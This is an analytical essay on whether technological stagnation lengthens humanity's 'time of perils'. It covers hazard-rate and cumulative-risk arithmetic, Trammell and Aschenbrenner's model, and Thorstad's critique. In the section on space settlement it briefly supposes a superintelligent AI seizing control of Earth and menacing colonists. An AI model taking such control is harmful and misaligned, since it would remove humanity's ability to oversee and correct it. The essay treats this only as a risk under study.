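# Whether technological stagnation lengthens humanity's time of perils

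## The time of perils and how risk adds up over time

The time of perils is a supposed period of history in which humanity has the means to destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Several philosophers and economists believe that it began in the twentieth century and will end within a few centuries, in either destruction or safety. If they are right, the outcome depends heavily on how technology develops in the meantime, because technology supplies both the weapons and many of the possible protections. Some of them argue that a society that stopped developing new technology would stay in danger until a catastrophe eventually destroyed it. Others doubt that humanity will ever become safe, or think that new inventions are the main threat and that a society would be safer without them.

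The danger is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half of all people and left the rest to rebuild would not count.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Intelligent life discovers the laws of nature and soon has devices that can save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilizations "safely pass through the time of perils" by setting limits on what anyone may do, and the others perish. Sagan also thought that every surviving civilization would have to travel into space, since asteroids and comets threaten every inhabited planet in the long run. He wanted both restraint and further progress, so people on either side of the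 argument about stagnation can find support in his work.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit had made a related claim ten years earlier, writing in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. By 2011 he was calling them humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", which people would survive if they acted wisely. MacAskill (2020), who collects Parfit's statements in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. Parfit offered a reason only in a 2015 talk, where he said that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history as long as everyone lives on one planet.

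Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea much more fully in *The Precipice* (2020). He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the atomic bomb first raised the risks humans pose to themselves above the natural background. He expects the era that followed to be the most dangerous humanity will ever face, because humanity's power has grown exponentially and its wisdom has not kept up. He uses the term "existential security" for the condition that would follow this era, in which the risk is low and stays low.

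These writers differ on what would end the danger. Ord emphasizes wisdom and better institutions, which a society might acquire without inventing anything. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment that the EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes, relies mostly on technology: cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space, and AI systems that block hostile ones. A society that stopped developing new technology would therefore lose most of the ways Shulman sees to end the danger, though it might still be able to pursue some of Ord's.

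MacAskill adds that the danger in a time of perils has to be *unusual*. If the risk is high now and will stay high forever, humanity has no long future to protect. The time of perils is therefore a claim about how risk changes over time, and a little arithmetic shows which patterns of risk allow a long future.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the period's cumulative risk, X. The probability of surviving the period is e^(-X), where e is about 2.718, because each short stretch of time multiplies the chance of survival by a number slightly below one. X can grow well beyond 1, so it is not a probability.

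If the hazard of catastrophe is a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard X over a century is 0.1, and humanity has about a 90.5% chance of surviving. Over a millennium X is 1, and the chance of survival falls to about 37%. Over ten thousand years X is 10, and the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

The 0.1% figure is illustrative but not outlandish. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe in a century comes to about 0.18% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The risk from natural hazards is far smaller, at less than 1 in 870,000 a year according to an estimate cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

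A lower constant hazard delays the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. If humanity cut the hazard from 0.1% to 0.001% a year and held it there, the average wait would rise from a thousand years to a hundred thousand, but the cumulative risk X would still grow without limit. The long-run survival probability, the chance that no existential catastrophe ever happens, is above zero only if the cumulative risk over all time is finite. This requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough.

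The table shows the chance of survival under three hazards that all start at 0.1% a year, where t is the number of years from now.

| Hazard per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (constant) | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(1,000 + t) | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000/(1,000 + t)² | 91.3% | 60.7% | 40.3% | 36.8% | 36.8% |

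In the middle row, the hazard keeps falling toward zero, yet catastrophe is still certain eventually. Each time the quantity 1,000 + t doubles, the cumulative risk grows by the same amount (about 0.69) and the chance of survival halves, and these doublings never end. In the bottom row, the hazard falls with the square of time, the cumulative risk over all time is exactly 1, and humanity has a 37% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general rule that when the hazard falls in proportion to t^(-κ), the cumulative risk over all time is finite only if κ is greater than 1. The hazard in the middle row falls like 1/t, so κ is exactly 1 and the total is infinite.

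After a hundred years the three rows differ by less than one percentage point. People living through that century could not tell from their survival alone which row applied to them.

*What is existential security* (Aird 2020) quotes a similar example from Ord, measured in centuries. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be more than 90%. Ord concludes that humanity should treat risk as a budget for its whole future and use it sparingly.

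Aird notes that "for ever" is an idealization. If stars can support life for another trillion years, a constant hazard of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to a total risk of only about 1%. A hazard of 0.1% a year is 100 billion times higher, and would make catastrophe almost certain within ten thousand years.

Some versions of the time of perils don't assume that humanity survives for ever. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), models it as a number of dangerous centuries followed by a much lower, constant risk (the post-peril risk). Suppose the risk is 20% a century for three centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Humanity then has a 51% chance of surviving the dangerous centuries, and its expected future is about 513 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20%, the expected future would be four centuries. Nearly all of this difference comes from the assumption that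 the post-peril risk is low.

### Stagnation, pauses and slowdowns

People use "stopping technology" to mean several things. Stagnation is a permanent halt at one level of technology, as would happen if a world government banned all new inventions and never lifted the ban. A pause is a temporary halt, such as a ten-year moratorium on a line of research that then resumes where it left off. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower speed. If governments halved their research budgets, all the advances that would have taken fifty years would still arrive, but they might take a hundred.

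A pause, a slowdown and permanent stagnation add very different amounts of risk. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.1% a year until it reaches safety. A ten-year pause adds 0.01 to the cumulative risk, which lowers the chance of long-run survival by about 1% of its value. A slowdown that delays safety from fifty years to a hundred adds 0.05. Permanent stagnation adds 0.1 every century, so the chance of long-run survival goes to zero. Showing that stagnation is fatal therefore doesn't show that a pause is dangerous, and a pause that people used to prepare for the next technology might even prevent at least as much risk as it added.

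The literature does not always distinguish stagnation from a pause. In a 2020 version of the growth paper, Aschenbrenner warned that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". Short-term stagnation is a pause, and its harm depends on how high the hazard is while it lasts and on what follows.

Laws, treaties and habits can still change when technology stagnates, and the hazard may change with them. Whether they could change it enough is disputed.

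### State risk and transition risk

The examples so far assume state risk, which is danger that comes with time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are one example, since each year they exist brings some chance that somebody uses them. Natural hazards usually work the same way. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it.

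Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "step risk" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The usual example is the first AI system far more capable than humans. The danger arises when people build it. Taking twice as long to build it does not generally double the danger, and may reduce it if people use the time well.

Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy the civilization that draws them. The economist Charles Jones similarly models technological progress as a game of Russian roulette. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, Jones assumes that each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however quickly it comes. In this model, slowing down doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level of technology, and the only way to avoid further risk is to stop advancing.

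A halt thus prevents the transition risk of technologies that are never developed, but prolongs the state risk of those that already exist. In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) complain that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. That assumption is hard to defend in a world with nuclear weapons, though it would be fair in a world with no dangerous technology.

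Many technologies carry both kinds of risk, as Sagan's discussion of asteroids shows. He estimated that civilization-threatening impacts occur about every 200,000 years on average, so a society that never learned to deflect asteroids would eventually suffer one. But anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Sagan thought this misuse was the larger and more immediate danger, and advised waiting decades, probably centuries, until political institutions were fit to handle the technology. In the terms used above, he recommended pausing one technology but thought stagnation would be fatal.

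Once somebody could move asteroids, the danger of misuse would also last for as long as they kept that ability, so a transition would have created a new state risk. This is a reason to be wary of the EA Forum entry's inference that most existential risk must come from transitions because most of it is human-made. Nuclear weapons are human-made too, and much of their danger comes from the arsenals that have been kept ready since their invention.

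### Extinction and lost potential

One objection to stagnation is the prediction that it makes extinction more likely. A separate objection is that stagnation is itself a catastrophe, however long people survive it, because humanity would never become most of what it could have been. This second objection is mainly a claim about what is valuable, and someone could accept it while believing that a halted society would be perfectly safe.

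Extinction and permanent stagnation are easy to confuse because the standard definition of existential risk covers both. Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad quotes, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. On a broad reading, a comfortable society that gave up inventing would suffer an existential catastrophe by doing so. Stagnation would then lead to catastrophe by definition, whatever the hazard rate.

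The narrower definition given at the start avoids this. It still covers some outcomes in which people survive, perhaps including the two Ord described to Fitch, a ruined planet where humans can never again be more than foragers and a permanent totalitarian state that enslaves everyone. It does not cover a free and prosperous society merely because its technology has stopped improving. For the time of perils, the question is whether stagnation would make such a society more likely to go extinct or suffer an equally complete collapse.

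There are three main positions on whether stagnation lengthens the time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a society that stops developing technology still faces the risk from its existing technology until catastrophe comes, so lasting safety, if humanity can reach it at all, requires further development. Thorstad replies that there is little good evidence that risk will soon fall to a very low level, so further development may bring humanity no closer to safety. Defenders of halting, who can draw on models like Jones's, hold that the greatest dangers lie in discoveries nobody has made yet, and that humanity would do better to live with its current risks than to risk creating worse ones.

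## The case that stagnation prolongs the danger

In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner argued that stagnation is dangerous, though people who fear new technology often assume it is the safe alternative to risky growth. Humanity already has the means to destroy itself, so if progress stopped now "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk" until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe came. Aschenbrenner conceded that growth might raise the danger at first, but argued that it would also get humanity past the danger sooner.

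Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) reprinted a passage from the essay that explains why reaching the peak of the risk sooner is better. If one plots the risk over time, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens depends on the area under the curve. Faster growth brings the peak forward, but it also narrows the hump, which shrinks the area.

MacAskill made a similar argument in the chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. A climber who stays in one place eventually tires and falls, and only the summit is safe. He argues that if technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning coal and oil, with nothing able to replace them on the same scale, until they had badly damaged the climate or run out of fuel. MacAskill calls such a level of technology unsustainable.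 He thinks today's level may be unsustainable too, for instance if people can engineer pandemics but cannot yet reliably stop them.

Stagnation can happen without anyone choosing it. MacAskill worries that falling birth rates will leave fewer researchers, so that progress slows while humanity still needs it.

*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic, explains this alarm differently. It says that MacAskill and like-minded philosophers fear stagnation because it would delay or prevent a vast digital civilization in space, and that they would count even a peaceful, ecologically balanced Earth as a catastrophe. That is the objection about lost potential. Somebody with no interest in space could still accept the argument about unsustainable levels, which is that a society can't safely stay where it is.

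The cliff analogy is persuasive, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. Nobody has shown that technology has a summit where the danger ends. Climbers also tend to fall while they are moving, and technological progress may likewise be riskier than stagnation.

### How the paper changed

Aschenbrenner's essay popularized *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper that has changed a good deal since its first draft. Aschenbrenner wrote that draft alone, at Columbia University, and dated it September 2019. In the draft, the hazard rises with the economy's total consumption and falls with its spending on safety. For moderate parameter values, the hazard first rises and then falls. If the hazard grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research yields too little, an eventual catastrophe is inevitable. The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, published a later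 version by Aschenbrenner in 2020.

Philip Trammell, an economist who had mentored Aschenbrenner on the first draft, then joined him as coauthor. The institute's 2024 working paper has two different abstracts. In the one that names Aschenbrenner first, acceleration typically lowers the risk of catastrophe. The one that names Trammell first adds the important restriction that the acceleration be "sector-neutral", meaning that it speeds up all technologies alike.

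The December 2024 version also starts from a much simpler model, with no economy in it. According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad had objected that the earlier model treated consumption as the source of dangers that more plausibly come from technology. In the new model the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it avoids this criticism. Another version followed in December 2025.

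The 2024 text concludes that *permanent* stagnation can guarantee a catastrophe that humanity might otherwise have avoided. This claim replaces the early warning about short-term stagnation, and is narrower and much better supported.

### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a single number, A, for the state of technology as a whole, and assume that the hazard rate, δ(A), depends on nothing else. Each value of A stands for everything people know how to do, whether harmful or protective. A society may know how to engineer pathogens but also how to detect new diseases, make vaccines and run quarantines, and δ(A) is the danger that remains on balance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "technology" broadly enough to include advances in game theory, which may make nuclear war less likely.

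In the model, A grows without limit, and the hazard is above zero at every level of A. The model leaves out natural hazards such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that including technology's ability to protect people from these hazards would strengthen their results.

The usual way to find the cumulative risk X is to add up the hazard year by year. But technology passes through each level exactly once, so one can also add up the risk level by level. Let v(A) be the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Crossing a thin slice of technology of width dA then takes dA/v(A) years. The society faces the hazard δ(A) throughout those years, so the slice contributes δ(A)/v(A) × dA to the total. Adding up all the slices gives

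X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

where the first integral runs over all future time and the second over all levels of technology from the present one upwards.

Speed appears only in the denominator. A society that moves faster through a range of technology levels spends less time in that range and faces less risk there, while its risk at every other level stays the same. Faster passage therefore never raises the cumulative risk, X. If X is finite, faster passage lowers it and improves the chance of long-run survival. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount, so catastrophe is still certain.

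Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this setting nobody who cares only about humanity's long-run survival has a reason to slow technology down. If advanced technology will eventually be safe, humanity should get there quickly. If it won't be, speed makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. They credit Bostrom and Ord with noting the point informally. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, compares the argument to climbing a ladder on which every rung is dangerous, so that a slower climb means more time on each rung.

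### A worked example

Suppose there are three levels of technology. Level 1 carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, level 2 carries 0.3%, and level 3 is perfectly safe. At the normal speed of progress, levels 1 and 2 each last 100 years. They add 0.1 and 0.3 to the cumulative risk, for a total of 0.4, which gives humanity a 67% chance of surviving for ever. At double speed, they each last only 50 years, so the cumulative risk falls to 0.2 and the chance of survival rises to 82%.

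The table compares these two societies with two others that stop advancing forever, one at level 1 and one as soon as it reaches level 2.

| Chance of surviving for | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 90.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Double speed | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Permanent halt at level 1 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 67.0% | 36.8% | 0.7% |
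| Permanent halt at level 2 | 90.5% | 67.0% | 36.8% | 6.1% | practically 0 |

The faster society looks worse at first. After a century it has an 82% chance of still existing, compared with more than 90% for the society at normal speed, because only the faster society has already been through level 2. People in the faster society would see the hazard triple fifty years early, and might reasonably blame the acceleration. In the slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility that such growth only appears risky because it increases the hazard in the short term without increasing the cumulative risk.

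The society that stops at level 1 is as safe as the society at normal speed for the first century and safer for the next three, since it never faces the dangers of level 2. By year 400, the two are equally likely to have survived. After that the halted society falls further behind, with a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

Four hundred years is longer than most people plan for. Somebody who cared mainly about their grandchildren would choose to stop at level 1, and nothing in the model gives them a reason to choose otherwise. According to the slides, concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. The case against stagnation depends on giving real weight to people who will live many centuries from now.

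The height of the peak also matters. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a reader doubted that humanity should hurry through the time of perils if the peak ahead is high enough. Suppose level 2 carried a risk of 3% a year instead of 0.3%. The chance of surviving to reach level 3 would be only 4.5% at normal speed. Doubling the speed would raise it to 21%, so hurrying would still help a society that was going to pass through level 2 anyway. But for 3,100 years, a society that stopped at level 1 would be more likely to have survived than one moving at normal speed. A higher peak doesn't refute the theorem, but it greatly lengthens the time before the theorem matters.

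### Booms, leaps and lasting accelerations

The result applies to lasting progress. Suppose that in year 50 a burst of investment lifts the society at normal speed from level 1 to level 2, and that ten years later a depression returns it to where it would otherwise have been. For those ten years it has faced a risk of 0.3% a year instead of 0.1%, which adds 0.02 to the cumulative risk, and it still has to go through all of level 2 later. Its chance of long-run survival falls from 67.0% to 65.7%.

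Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a temporary "level effect" and show that it can raise or lower cumulative risk. The change equals the difference between the two hazard rates multiplied by the length of the boom. A ten-year boom that lifted the society from level 2 to the safe level 3 would therefore reduce cumulative risk by 0.03, even if the society then fell back.

Now suppose the society keeps its gains. In year 50 it jumps to the point it would otherwise have reached in year 150, then continues at normal speed. The hazard triples immediately, as it did in the boom, but the society skips 50 years at level 1 and 50 years at level 2. Those years would have added 0.2 to the cumulative risk, so its chance of survival rises to 82%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve and moving everything after it forward.

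Smaller accelerations work the same way. If technology moves at double speed for one year, the society gets through two years of development in one and avoids a year at roughly its current hazard. At level 1, that removes a risk of about 0.001, so modest changes of speed affect survival only slightly.

A *permanent* acceleration can do more, because it can make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard at level A is 1/A a year, and A starts at 1,000. If A rises by 1 every year, the hazard after t years is 1/(1,000 + t), which falls so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. If progress keeps speeding up, so that A reaches (1,000 + t)²/1,000 after t years, the hazard is 1,000/(1,000 + t)², and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for ever, as in the earlier table. Doubling the original speed would not be enough, because the total hazard over all future years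 is infinite and would still be infinite if halved.

### Why a permanent halt is fatal in the model

When technology stops advancing, the society stays at one level forever. Even if the hazard at that level is small, the cumulative risk over infinite time is infinite, so the chance of long-run survival is zero. This holds even if the society could have reached safety by continuing to advance. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks".

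The short proof relies on the model's assumption that only technology can change the hazard, so the hazard stays constant once technology halts. Without that assumption, the hazard might stay above zero but fall fast enough that catastrophe is not certain.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what "technology" includes. If it includes better treaties, inspections and government, then a society that keeps improving these has not stagnated, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If it includes only machines and scientific knowledge, the theorem also requires the assumption that no institutional reform could reduce the hazard fast enough. That assumption is open to question, since a world that banned new inventions while dismantling its nuclear arsenals would not obviously be doomed.

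The theorem also provides no timescale. Its conclusion is the same whether a halted society's expected lifespan is a thousand years or a million.

Returning to a safer level of technology does not avoid the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a huge shock that puts the world back in its 1924 state. The hazard might well be much lower than today's, but as technology recovered, people would largely have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialization and biotechnological dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if this happened often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

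They don't estimate the danger of a replay, but a simulation elsewhere in their paper allows a rough estimate. The simulated annual hazard begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and grows by 2% a year to about 0.1% today. Over those 75 years, the total risk is about 4%. A single replay would then reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 4% in relative terms, and seventeen replays would roughly halve it. This assumes that nobody learns anything from the previous round, but survivors who remembered the Cuban missile crisis might manage a similar crisis better or avoid building the missiles.

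MacAskill's example of the 1920s suggests that a world returned to 1924 could not stay there comfortably, because its coal and oil would run out. That could impoverish billions of people without killing everyone or preventing a later recovery, so it is not an existential catastrophe as defined here. A world without nuclear weapons or genetic engineering may have had a very low hazard, and the example doesn't show otherwise. It is better evidence that a level of technology can be impossible to sustain than that staying at that level leads to extinction.

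### What the result depends on

The advantage of continuing disappears if no safe level lies ahead. Suppose that level 3 in the worked example carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year for ever. Catastrophe would then be certain on every path, so all paths would rank equally under the theorem, even though societies on some would last much longer than on others. A society that stopped at level 1 would last 1,000 years on average. One that continued at normal speed would last about 307 years, and one at double speed about 257, because it would reach the most dangerous level sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, when discussing a later model, that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy in this way.

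They acknowledge that the simple model offers no reason to expect safety. If technology has so far increased the hazard, they write, following the model means accelerating on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add a second model, in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety.

The result also requires all technologies to advance together. Because the model represents technology with a single number, a society can move faster or slower along a fixed path but can't choose a different one. In practice, governments can support vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in overall speed. In the worked example, suppose the extra danger at level 2 came from a single technology, and society could reach level 3 on time without it. Withholding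 that technology would keep the hazard at 0.1% for the second century and give an 82% chance of survival, the same as doubling the speed of all technology.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes the same criticism of the single number and studies the choice of direction in AI. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces this to 51% without changing when each new capability arrives. These figures are based on assumed risks and are not forecasts, but they show how much can depend on direction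 when speed stays the same.

Faster, Please! overlooks this restriction when it concludes that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. A theorem about speeding up every technology equally does not apply to speeding up one of them. Accelerating a single dangerous technology could bring its risks sooner without speeding up the protections against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety measures improve with time rather than with technological progress, and faster progress makes catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived.

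Finally, the model assumes that speed itself adds no danger. If doubling the speed of technology also doubled the hazard at each level, the faster society would face 0.2% and then 0.6% a year, for 50 years each. Its cumulative risk would be 0.4, the same as at normal speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI. In Gan's model, slower development adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged.

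In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that rapid experimentation may be disproportionately dangerous, in which case there is a limit to how fast a society should go. 2PM, a business newsletter, quotes this passage but goes further, concluding from the paper that pausing "merely increases exposure time". That would follow if all the risk came from existing technology and people did nothing useful during the pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do maintain that the safest speed is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk, and they add in the abstract that it "may easily be high". But a speed above zero can still be far below today's, so someone could accept the case against stagnation and also want technology to develop much more slowly than it does now.

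## The case that no safe period is in prospect

The argument against stagnation is much weaker if humanity will never reach a safe level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that believers in the time of perils have mostly asserted the idea without defending it in depth. They credit this criticism to Thorstad, who sets it out at length in *High risk, low reward*.

Thorstad mainly asks how much priority reducing existential risk should have. Many philosophers who think this risk is very high this century also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad argues that if the risk is that high, reducing it is much less valuable than they think, unless the risk will soon fall sharply. He doesn't dispute their ethics, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how the risk will change.

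### If the risk never falls

Thorstad begins with what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, which makes the expected value of the future

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

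The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, which is Thorstad's stand-in for the pessimists' estimates, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. If it survives, it gets this century and can expect four more, so the expected gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. At a risk of 2%, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival would bring an expected fifty centuries, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, so even removing all of it would be worth only one century.

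Thorstad considers assumptions that would make reducing the risk more valuable. Later centuries might be better than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If a century's value grew with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20% a century, and 49,950 at 0.2%. Alternatively, institutions founded today might lower the risk permanently. But cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would still leave a risk of 18% a century, and would be worth only five-ninths of a present century. Even a 90% cut in every century would be worth only 45.

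Making the future better, or permanently a little safer, therefore adds little value while the risk stays near 20%. Humanity can expect a long future only if the risk falls far below that level.

### How short the peril must be, and how low the risk after it

In Thorstad's Time of Perils model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a post-peril risk, r_l, which lasts for ever. The value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

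fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

where V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l is the value of the future that begins once the peril is over. The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds one century. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. Cutting the risk raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must then also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries before it can enjoy V_safe.

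The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, and the chance of reaching safety without the cut, (1 − r)^N.

| Length of the peril, in centuries | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching safety | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Value if the post-peril risk is 1% a century | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value if it is 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
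| Value if it is 0.01% | 160.0 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The values recomputed from the formula agree with Thorstad's table, but the text of his penultimate draft contains an error. It gives a value of 160 centuries for a two-century peril and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, when the correct value is 16. A value of 160 would require a post-peril risk of 0.01%. The correction helps his argument, since it makes even a favorable version of the time of perils a tenth as valuable as the draft states.

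Thorstad concludes that the astronomical value disappears unless the peril is short and the risk after it is very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so spending heavily on staying alive makes sense. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

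How short the peril has to be depends on how dangerous it is. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, but if it is 2%, the chance is 82%. Thorstad's objection therefore applies mainly to people who think the risk is very high, as he intends. Somebody who thinks the danger is real but moderate can allow a thousand years or more for it to end.

Even his safe period eventually ends, so the long-run probability of survival in this model is zero whether or not humanity reaches that period. If the post-peril risk is 0.1% a century, the safe period lasts about 100,000 years on average.

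### Whether people will learn to control what they invent

Pessimists believe the present is dangerous because people have invented things with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future inventions will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will soon learn to manage the technologies they create.

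That demand is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk will keep rising. More powerful technology also provides more powerful protection, and a society that can design any pathogen may also be able to detect and block any pathogen. The net effect could be more risk or less, and there is little history to extrapolate from beyond the sharp rise in risk in the twentieth century.

One common answer is that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan and Ord both describe the present danger as a gap between power and wisdom, and Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century. Thorstad mainly objects that these writers don't explain in detail what would make humanity much wiser, or how greater wisdom would cut the risk hundreds of times over. He welcomes the trends Bostrom mentions, such as less prejudice and more familiarity with abstract risks, but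 considers them far too modest.

Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single young agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people change little. Thorstad examines both virtues. A more patient humanity would give future generations a voice, perhaps through citizens' assemblies or special commissioners. But voters might reject a government much more patient than they are, and the pessimist's argument requires a government willing to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future.

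On unity, Thorstad reasons that a country with 5% of the world's population has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival, so merging it into a world government would make existential risk at most twenty times more important to its rulers. He thinks that is far too little. This calculation is doubtful. He writes that many nations have at least 5% of the world's people, but only India and China do. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, has less than 1%, so the risk would become over a hundred times more important to its government. More importantly, unity would do more than make governments care more about survival, because countries that had truly merged would have no reason to aim missiles at one another or race for new weapons. Thorstad is still right that nobody has explained how such a union would come about.

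If Thorstad is right to doubt that wisdom will end the danger, a society whose technology has stopped advancing has little prospect of making itself safe. His objection therefore weakens both the time of perils hypothesis and the hope that people could halt technology first and then become safe through reform.

### Whether settling other planets would help

A catastrophe on one planet might spare people on another. Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would protect well against natural disasters, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer huge asteroid impacts in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, so removing the natural risk entirely would lower the total only from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Settlements might also help people survive extreme climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only 1 in 1,000.

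Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from engineered pandemics and hostile AI, and Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would be safe from either. A superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth would be unlikely to leave the colonists alone, and anyone able to infect every person on Earth might manage to infect Mars too. But these are extreme cases, and a colony with sealed habitats and months of warning would be well placed to keep out an ordinary epidemic. The colony would therefore help most in catastrophes that some people on Earth would probably survive anyway.

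Settlements around other stars would be much better protected. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom Thorstad cites, argues that if nothing travels faster than light, people spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another system. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 1.2% chance of lasting even two millennia. If it is 2%, the chance is 67%, so this reply too is much stronger against pessimists than against people with moderate estimates.

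Thorstad also rejects an economic argument that societies will buy enough safety as they grow wealthier. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false", but in the later *High risk, low reward* he concludes that it is not well supported. The milder verdict fits his arguments better, because he finds faults in several reasons for expecting safety but has no positive evidence that the danger will last.

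### The argument he leaves out

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the peril, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. He says in a footnote that the question is too large for the paper. This is a serious gap, because many of the people he is answering base their case on AI more than on wisdom or space travel.

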